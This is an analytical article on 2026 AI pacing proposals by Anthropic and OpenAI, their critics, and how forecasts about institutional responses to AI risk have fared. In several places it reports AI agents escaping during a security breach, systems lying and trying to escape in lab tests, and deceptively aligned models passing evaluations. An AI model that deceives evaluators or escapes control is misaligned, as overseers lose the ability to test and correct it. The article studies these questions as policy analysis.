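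Amodei also announced a rule aimed at recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt. The wait gives staff time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. Amodei called the rule an experiment and compared such a wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

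Amodei asked Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, with a qualified agency able to extend the period. His four other principles for legislation were risk assessments before training or internal use, testing by public agencies or licensed outsiders, embedded evaluators, and controls on the general pace of AI development. Mathur explained in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that regulators could block a model's release, its training and its use inside the company if the risk was unacceptable. This would extend regulation considerably, since most existing laws take effect when a company sells something. Amodei also wanted states to keep the right to pass stricter rules.

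Amodei still rejected a full halt, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. On his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz pointed out that Amodei did not explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would find out if it couldn't. Only the first of Amodei's three reasons depends on what other countries do, so he might oppose even a pause that included China. Mowshowitz wanted him to say plainly whether he would.

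In OpenAI's essay, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. They argued that people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they could no longer understand its decisions. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quoted Altman's admission that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about".

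A limit of this kind needs a measure, and OpenAI suggested combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 before seeing them, its perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as it would be in a choice among four equally likely words. More capable models generally have lower perplexity, and OpenAI called perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ.

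Pachocki had proposed the idea on 22 November. He conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI promised to publish its own figures, but outsiders cannot check them because they come from its internal code. The essay did not specify where the first limit should be, who would verify that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

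Amodei wanted a law, while Altman and Brockman wanted common standards among developers and gave governments no specific role. They wanted shared standards because OpenAI was making large safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals were making similar ones. They wrote that the company would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control of the future, a promise quoted in full in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The promise does not bind OpenAI to anything until somebody defines what counts as surrendering control.

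Criticism came quickly, some of it from people who want faster development. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei had thought hard about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could shut it down. He also expected rules for frontier developers to help the largest companies keep out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Most of these rules would not apply to small companies until they trained a frontier model, and any company able to pay for that could also pay for the tests. His worry about officials is harder to answer, because an agency with power over training could use it to punish a company for political reasons.

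### Six weeks against a lead of a few months

Amodei called the delay "very substantial". He wrote that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up almost half of Anthropic's lead if that lead were three months, about a quarter if it were six months, and about an eighth if it were twelve.

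These are upper estimates, because starting to train a model six weeks late may not delay its release by as much. In the meantime, Anthropic can prepare data, test methods and keep improving models it has already pretrained, and it may have more chips in January than it had in November. But METR found that Anthropic's systems were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Business Standard, so a rival might now gain in six weeks what would have taken twelve in 2025.

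Anthropic gave up more by delaying Mythos earlier in the year. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* noted. By those dates, the Mythos delay lasted more than twice as long, but it attracted no comparable call for new laws.

The delay looks even smaller next to the extra time Amodei hoped for. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment research. To gain even one year, Anthropic and its rivals would each have to repeat the six-week delay eight or nine times.

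The 14-day wait delays research even less at present, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new one would make them 10% faster, the wait's ten working days set them back about one day. If a new model made research twice as fast, the same wait would set them back five days, and a 90-day wait would set them back more than a month. The rule therefore slows research more as AI takes over more of the work, which is when Amodei wants it to, but it also becomes more tempting to drop.

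Meanwhile the companies kept launching products. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and then Sol and Luna. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November, and charged 20% less for API access to the new Astra than to GPT-6 Astra, according to The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Google launched four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and claimed that the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents.

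Three companies had released at least twelve models in eleven weeks. None of these launches broke a promise, because Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, and Hassabis had endorsed a direction without committing Google to any step. In September, Google executive Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Online critics joked that Google had reached it while Amodei was asking the government to stop it. By December, the competition had not slowed enough for customers to notice.

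### What an outsider can check

| Date in 2026 | Decision | What the company gave up | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI pauses training of models it means to release | Research time, and several weeks on GPT-6 Astra | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| August | Anthropic halts outside cyber evaluations and pauses some training and new features | Research time and product work | Several weeks |
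| September | OpenAI pauses training and internal use of its most capable models | Research time | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | An upgrade planned for October | Until GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| November | Anthropic postpones pretraining of its next model | Part of its lead | At least six weeks |
| November | Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | Sales of models it has not yet released | Until it can detect misuse better |

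Outsiders can check releases most easily, because anyone can see that GPT-6.1 Astra never went on sale, but they know of the October plan only from press reports. Training pauses leave no public trace. OpenAI disclosed its first pause afterwards and announced the end of the second three weeks late.

Tech Trenches, a blog by a software engineer, objected to Anthropic's six-week delay on the grounds that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date or would see the run begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The blog also found that Anthropic had already told investors, in the prospectus for its share sale filed on 26 October, that it had recently put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Anthropic listed this among the risks to its business.

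The prospectus makes the delay easier to believe, because a company can be sued for misleading investors in such a document, and Anthropic had no reason to invent a fact that made its shares less attractive. It also shows that Anthropic chose to slow down before its shares began trading on 19 November, when it had the most to lose by worrying buyers. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the second essay, but this may have had nothing to do with the delay, because an index company was adding them to its indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy.

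Embedded evaluators are supposed to solve the verification problem. Amodei reported on 30 November that Anthropic had begun working with them, and OpenAI had promised to match the commitment. Mowshowitz praised the companies for letting evaluators in, but wrote that they were not giving them the full access of an employee, partly to protect their intellectual property. If he is right, evaluators may be able to confirm that a training run has started late, but would find it harder to judge whether research on a new model during its 14-day wait is safety work, which the rule allows, or capabilities work, which it forbids.

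### Preparation or shock

Anthropic had called for a slowdown before any breach became public. According to The Next Web, it published a paper on 5 June urging frontier developers to slow down together because recursive self-improvement might outpace society's ability to manage the risks. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* explained that the company would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. No other company joined, so the proposal had no effect.

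Comparing June with September gives a rough idea of the breaches' effect. The same company had the same worry in both months, but after the breaches it paused some training without waiting for anyone, and three of its competitors' leaders endorsed a slower pace. The breaches probably also made the employees' letter of 28 July easier to sign. OpenAI stopped some of its work immediately after the attack, which it would hardly have done that week otherwise.

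Between June and September, AI was also advancing faster, Astra approached a threshold OpenAI had set in advance, and an election was coming. Alabama had opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. When Amodei explained why he had changed his mind, he cited the speed of progress first and then the breach. The breaches alone therefore probably did not produce the September agreement, though they do explain its timing.

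Attention to AI risk since 2023 affected how the companies responded once they were alarmed. METR had people ready to investigate within weeks, partly because it had spent three years testing models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI had a Critical threshold to apply to Astra and could rewrite an existing policy instead of writing a new one, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described. Without such preparation, a company might have repaired the leak and said nothing more. But this preparation did not make OpenAI's test environments secure or enable it to notice the attack before the victim did.

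On the evidence to early December, the forecast that incidents change little is wrong about developers' short-term behaviour. Although the breaches killed nobody, companies paused work, cancelled a model and were still adding restrictions more than four months later. The forecast may yet prove right about the larger picture Soares had in mind, because OpenAI resumed training within weeks both times, Anthropic plans to start its next model in January, and their new limits are still either voluntary or only proposed.

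## How forecasters and critics have scored the record

Well before the breaches of July 2026, people who follow AI forecasting were debating whether the pessimists had been wrong about institutions. Some thought the events of 2023 had refuted them. Others thought the pessimists had underestimated the attention AI risk would get but might still be right that the response would fall short. The pessimists conceded part of the case against them. Critics of the AI companies doubted that the attention had achieved much beyond helping those companies.

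### The case that the forecast failed

In November 2023 Matthew Barnett, the critic who named the assumption of an "inattentive humanity", argued that this assumption was now clearly false. He pointed to Biden's executive order, the Bletchley summit, the extinction statement and the pause letter. These came while AI was still fairly harmless and had barely affected the economy, so he expected a stronger response as systems became more powerful.

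He gave three reasons for expecting society to keep responding. People think ahead and often take advice from well-informed experts. AI would improve continuously and noticeably over years, giving researchers time to demonstrate how models fail. And people naturally care about not being killed by AI. He worried more about hasty laws than about neglect, and cited a 1998 US copyright law that made it illegal to bypass digital locks, even for people who were not infringing copyright.

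The record supports some of these reasons better than others. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped while people could still stop them, the kind of early demonstration Barnett expected. Polls show that most Americans want the government to keep AI under human control. Governments have listened to experts less consistently. They backed Bengio's scientific report on the risks, then left catastrophic risk out of the Paris summit statement.

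Barnett also made a forecast that others could check. He gave a 60 to 90% probability that before 2035 the United States would adopt AI safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. He listed several methods that would count:

- testing a model rigorously in a simulation
- altering its weights to make it "drunk", then questioning it
- using a separate model as a lie detector
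- studying its internal workings for hidden motives
- making many slightly different copies, in the hope that an honest one exposes the rest.

Three years later, no American law does this. California's SB 53 comes closest. It requires developers to report some cases in which a model deceives them, but it does not prescribe any tests. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory outside tests in four areas, including loss of control, and for a government power to block models that fail, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Barnett's range still looks reasonable, because his forecast has eight years left to run and a leading developer is now asking for part of what he described.

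Barnett's broader prediction has done worse. When commenters pressed him, he explained that he expected rules to tighten as AI became more capable, not that the policies of 2023 were sufficient. Europe and several American states have tightened their rules, but the US federal government moved in the opposite direction for more than a year after January 2025, while models kept improving. One commenter had warned in 2023 that a Republican president might undo Biden's order, and that Rishi Sunak might lose office to someone less interested in AI risk. Trump did rescind the order, and Sunak lost the 2024 election, though Britain's institute continued after he left office.

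The strongest reply to Barnett, made by commenters, is that people worried about extinction deserved much of the credit for the response to AI risk. He thought the timing showed that impressive language models had prompted the response more than any campaign by effective altruists. Amodei's account of where company safety policies came from supports the commenters. Barnett also saw little value in forecasting a world without these campaigners, since they were certain to act. That is fair for a forecast, but he was also advising them to leave alone the problems that society would solve without them, and that advice depends on knowing what would happen if they did nothing.

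Readers also disputed Barnett's account of what Yudkowsky had predicted. Barnett traced the assumption that institutions would ignore AI risk partly to the 2011 scenario of a team in a basement, in which outsiders have nothing to react to. One defender of Yudkowsky replied that the debate had been about how few insights a team would need to build AGI, and that Yudkowsky had set aside "Who develops it, in what order". If so, the arrival of large AI companies does little to weaken Yudkowsky's argument.

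A 2013 essay by Yudkowsky, which Barnett cited, is harder to defend because its prediction was wrong by the end of 2023. Yudkowsky expected that even as AI became more sophisticated in full view of the public, most people would see no difference between the latest breakthrough and Deep Blue's chess victory, and only "the same tiny segment" of people would worry about the danger.

### Wrong about attention, perhaps right about adequacy

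In a forum discussion after the release of ChatGPT, an OpenAI employee wrote that "doomers" had been far too pessimistic about governance. He thought they should be less confident in their theories and in a sudden leap in AI abilities. He also suggested, as a rule of thumb, that people take AI risk seriously in proportion to how seriously they take AGI. Hinton and Bengio, for example, began to worry after they came to expect AGI sooner.

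This rule would explain the silence before 2022 differently from Yudkowsky, who thought people hid their worry for fear of looking foolish. If the rule is right, most officials had no worry to hide because they did not expect AGI, so ChatGPT could change their minds without any fire alarm.

A contributor who had shared the pessimism conceded that the basic idea of the fire alarm essay was false, because events had alarmed a good number of people and changed what was politically possible. He resolved to trust Yudkowsky's rhetoric less when no clearly stated model supported it. But he was still unsure how much pessimism was right, and he expected governments to do useless and even "actively catastrophically counter-productive" things within a few years.

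Some government actions were useless, such as promising thresholds in Seoul and never delivering them. Counterproductive actions are harder to identify. The order that took Anthropic's new models off the market in June 2026 disrupted customers for less than three weeks, which hardly seems catastrophic.

Another forum contributor thought that ChatGPT had been a fire alarm, but that concern might fade after about a year. In this scenario, people would dismiss the subject as stale when dangerous systems arrived two to four years later. Governments did turn towards growth and opportunity in 2025, but concern returned in 2026 as systems became more capable, which is closer to what Barnett expected.

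Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, told Barnett that he still did not expect any system of evaluation "that's robust to deceptive alignment". A deceptively aligned model behaves well because it recognises that its developers are testing it, so an ordinary test cannot expose it. Barnett asked whether "robust" meant catching every deception or only the most dangerous kinds most of the time. He expected researchers to build deceptive models on purpose in order to study them, and regulators to adapt if such models proved hard to catch.

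So far Habryka is right, since no government requires a test of this kind. But his expectation and Barnett's forecast could both prove correct in 2035. One of Barnett's critics bet on the prediction site Manifold that the forecast would come true, while expecting deception to remain mostly unsolved. A law could require all the methods on Barnett's list, and a sufficiently capable model might still pass, as the AI in Bostrom's story passes its researchers' careful tests.

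In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which models how quickly AI might automate its own development, called Amodei's November essay a step in the right direction. He supported several of its proposals, including compulsory testing. But he thought the response to AI risk fell short, since making that risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so he thought an international agreement was probably necessary.

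Lifland's group estimated how much time each of Amodei's measures would buy. The figures are medians, and the group stressed how uncertain they are.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic starts pretraining its next model six weeks late | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| Developers wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks before AI research is fully automated, and 4 weeks before nearly all white-collar work is |
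| A law makes them wait 60 to 90 days | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |

The model reduces the six-week delay to a few days because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thought this was a slight underestimate. The figures for the waiting periods assume that developers apply them the whole time AI is taking over its own development. They also depend on a model of that process, which nobody can check until the process happens. If the estimates are even roughly right, the most expensive voluntary delay in the record provided almost none of the time that Lifland thinks is needed.

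### What the pessimists have said since 2023

In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME*, "We are not prepared," and "There is no plan." Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compared him to Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted disaster from population growth. That criticism concerns his forecast about AI itself, so whether it is right doesn't depend on what governments did.

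Ten months later his institute acknowledged that its forecast of how people would respond had been partly wrong. In its strategy statement, MIRI (2024) said the public and policymakers had been "more receptive" to arguments about extinction than it expected, and it called their responses "pretty reasonable". Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, had attended a US Senate forum that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking attendees for their "p(doom)", their probability of an AI catastrophe. Bourgon wrote that nobody at MIRI would have predicted this level of interest at the start of 2023.

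The surprise led MIRI to make policy and communications its main priorities after years of technical research. Until recently, it had placed more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) gave the objective as persuading major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. But MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described the institute as more hopeful about such agreements only "relatively speaking". The strategy statement rated policy work "very unlikely to save us", but MIRI chose it because every other plan looked worse.

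MIRI, a small nonprofit, also proposed a fallback: if governments would not stop AI development, they should build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to halt dangerous projects later. In July 2026, two and a half years after that proposal, more than a thousand employees of AI companies made a similar request for tools to slow the industry down.

Lisa Thiergart, who contributed to MIRI's statement, disagreed with the new strategy. She expected that over the next one to three years, influencing decision-makers at the companies and building a scientific consensus would achieve more than regulation. That period is nearly over. The largest changes in the United States have been company decisions, which favours her view, though a security breach prompted several of them.

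Yudkowsky and Soares returned to a darker tone in 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the publisher's description, "the AI race has only intensified" since the extinction statement. Semafor reported in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* that the book leaves no room for compromise. Yudkowsky and Soares want even Safe Superintelligence, the company Ilya Sutskever started after leaving OpenAI, to shut down.

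They were less certain about warnings. The book's online supplement, *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), answers "Maybe." They argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make clumsy mistakes first, so any disaster people survive will involve a weaker system. Companies could then draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping make a weapon, its developer might say a smarter model would have seen through the trick.

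Yudkowsky and Soares also wrote that AI systems had already lied and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and that humanity had responded with "a collective shrug". They predicted that when systems tried a little harder to escape, "it won't be news". Less than a year later, such an attempt was news around the world. Mowshowitz, who already followed the subject closely, wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that until the Hugging Face breach he would have opposed forcing companies to slow down for its own sake.

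Another passage in the supplement has held up better. Yudkowsky and Soares allowed that a small disaster might lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government were ready to use the disaster to pass one. They compared this to the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Iraq had little to do with the attacks, but some officials already wanted to overthrow its government. Sanders and Casar's bill fits this description so far, since no AI system had come close to killing everyone when they proposed a ban.

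Soares has also described officials who are already worried. In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, he recalled a dinner at which some guests brought up terrorists using AI. An elected official replied that he was more worried about self-improving AI that could wipe out humanity and might exist within three years. Soares still concluded that "Humanity is simply not responding appropriately". Both can be true, because an official can be frightened in private and do little in public, but the official's worry fits poorly with collective indifference.

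### The charge that the attention served the companies

Some critics accept that institutions noticed the danger, but think companies turned the attention to their own advantage. The most developed version of this argument is Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a reply to Amodei's September essay. Karpf, who has spent years analysing the manifestos of technology executives, believes that Amodei is sincere but that his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he was not worried enough to delay selling shares. He thinks Amodei wants rules that require other companies to do what Anthropic already does, which would give Anthropic an advantage.

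Karpf thought embedded evaluators would lose their independence. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose large fines, but evaluators who work at Anthropic by invitation have no such backing. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs paying around $400,000, and he expected an evaluator with the same skills, working in the same office for a fifth of that, to eventually apply for one. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

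EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an article reprinted from The Conversation, listed other ways a slowdown could help the leading companies. A pause might put off strict laws such as the Sanders bill. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports might keep smaller rivals from catching up. The leading companies could also use the time to earn back what they spent. A pause would give them a convenient excuse if their models stopped improving.

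David Sacks made a similar charge from the other political side in September. He at least told the companies how they could answer it, by challenging them to slow down before any law required it.

Amodei explained in June 2026 why Anthropic asked for light rules first and stricter ones later. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so an early law might have imposed useless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore backed laws in California, New York and Illinois that mainly require transparency. After Mythos showed what frontier models could do, Anthropic asked for binding tests. Amodei admitted that even the newest government actions were at least a year behind the technology.

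Events since September answer some of these charges. Both companies slowed some work without waiting for a law, as Sacks had demanded, though only for weeks. Companies kept releasing stronger models throughout the autumn, which is evidence against the suggestion that a pause would disguise a plateau. A power to block dangerous models would also bind Anthropic as much as any other company, since it builds some of the most capable models.

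Other points still stand. Anthropic sold its shares in November, its draft bill would override some state laws, and its evaluators work at the company with its permission. Some critics also doubt that Anthropic knows how to keep people in charge of very powerful systems. In late November, thezvi's *AI #196* summed up the company's approach to that problem as "The Plan is No Plan", much the same complaint Yudkowsky made about the world in 2023.

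The capture argument supports the claim that the response to AI risk will be inadequate, because it explains why that response might stop at whatever the leading companies will accept. It does not support the forecast that institutions would ignore the risk, since companies could hardly exploit a fear that nobody else shared.

### Comparing later defences with the original claims

A forecaster moves the goalposts by replacing a failed prediction with an easier one and presenting the two as the same. The table compares the main defences with what the same people had written earlier.

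| Later defence | Earlier wording | Has the claim moved? |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2024: the response is better than expected but very unlikely to be enough | Yudkowsky, in *TIME*, in March 2023: governments must stop large training runs worldwide and enforce the ban | No. He set the standard before the summits and safety policies, and MIRI admitted its surprise |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025: there may be warning shots | Yudkowsky, 2017: "So there isn't going to be a fire alarm. Period." | Yes, to a weaker claim |
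| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025: the world has shrugged | Yudkowsky, 2013: only the same few people will worry | Partly. It narrows the claim to a lack of reaction to laboratory incidents |
| Forum contributor: governments may still do serious harm | The same person had doubted that any available policy would help | Yes, to a new and harsher prediction, though he admitted his earlier mistake |
| Barnett, 2023: the trend matters more than the first policies | He had predicted in the same post that rules would grow stricter | No, but the federal trend then went against him |

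A warning shot differs from a fire alarm because an accident can frighten people without producing common knowledge of what to do. Yudkowsky could therefore defend both his 2025 answer about warning shots and his 2017 claim that there would be no fire alarm. But in 2017 he also ruled out any moment before the end when people could discuss imminent AGI without fear of looking foolish, and his 2025 answer, "Maybe," is a much weaker forecast than that.

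### A worked example of updating

How much the events of 2023 should change a reader's mind depends on which claim they are testing. The numbers below are invented to show the reasoning.

Suppose a year like 2023, with its statements, summit, executive order and safety policies, had a 20% chance of happening if the inattention view was right, and a 70% chance if the rival view, that institutions would notice, was right. Such a year is 3.5 times as likely on the rival view (70 ÷ 20), so the odds shift by 3.5 to 1 against inattention. A reader who was 75% confident in inattention would go from odds of 3 to 1 in its favour to odds of 3 to 3.5, or about 46% confidence. A reader who started at 50% would end at about 22%.

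Suppose instead the claim is that institutions will respond inadequately. A pessimist who expected speeches and mild rules might have given the events of 2023 a 60% chance. If people who expected an adequate response gave them 70%, the odds shift against the claim by a factor of only about 1.2. The first reader's confidence in this second claim falls from 75% to about 72%, a much smaller drop than for the first claim.

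Later evidence can raise confidence in the second claim again. In 2025, Trump rescinded the federal order and summit texts moved away from catastrophe. If the pessimist had given such a year a 50% chance and the optimist 25%, the odds would double in the pessimist's favour, and the reader's confidence in inadequacy would rise from 72% to about 84%.

The result depends heavily on the starting numbers. In 2023, one commentator guessed that the chance, as seen five years earlier, of the US government doing something as good as Biden's order was only about 1%. Using 1% instead of 20% in the first calculation changes the shift to 70 to 1 and cuts the reader's confidence in inattention from 75% to about 4%. Counting the same evidence more than once also distorts the result. Treating the extinction statement, the summit and the executive order as three independent surprises of 3.5 to 1 would produce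 a shift of about 43 to 1, but all three followed from the release of ChatGPT, so most of the surprise should count only once.
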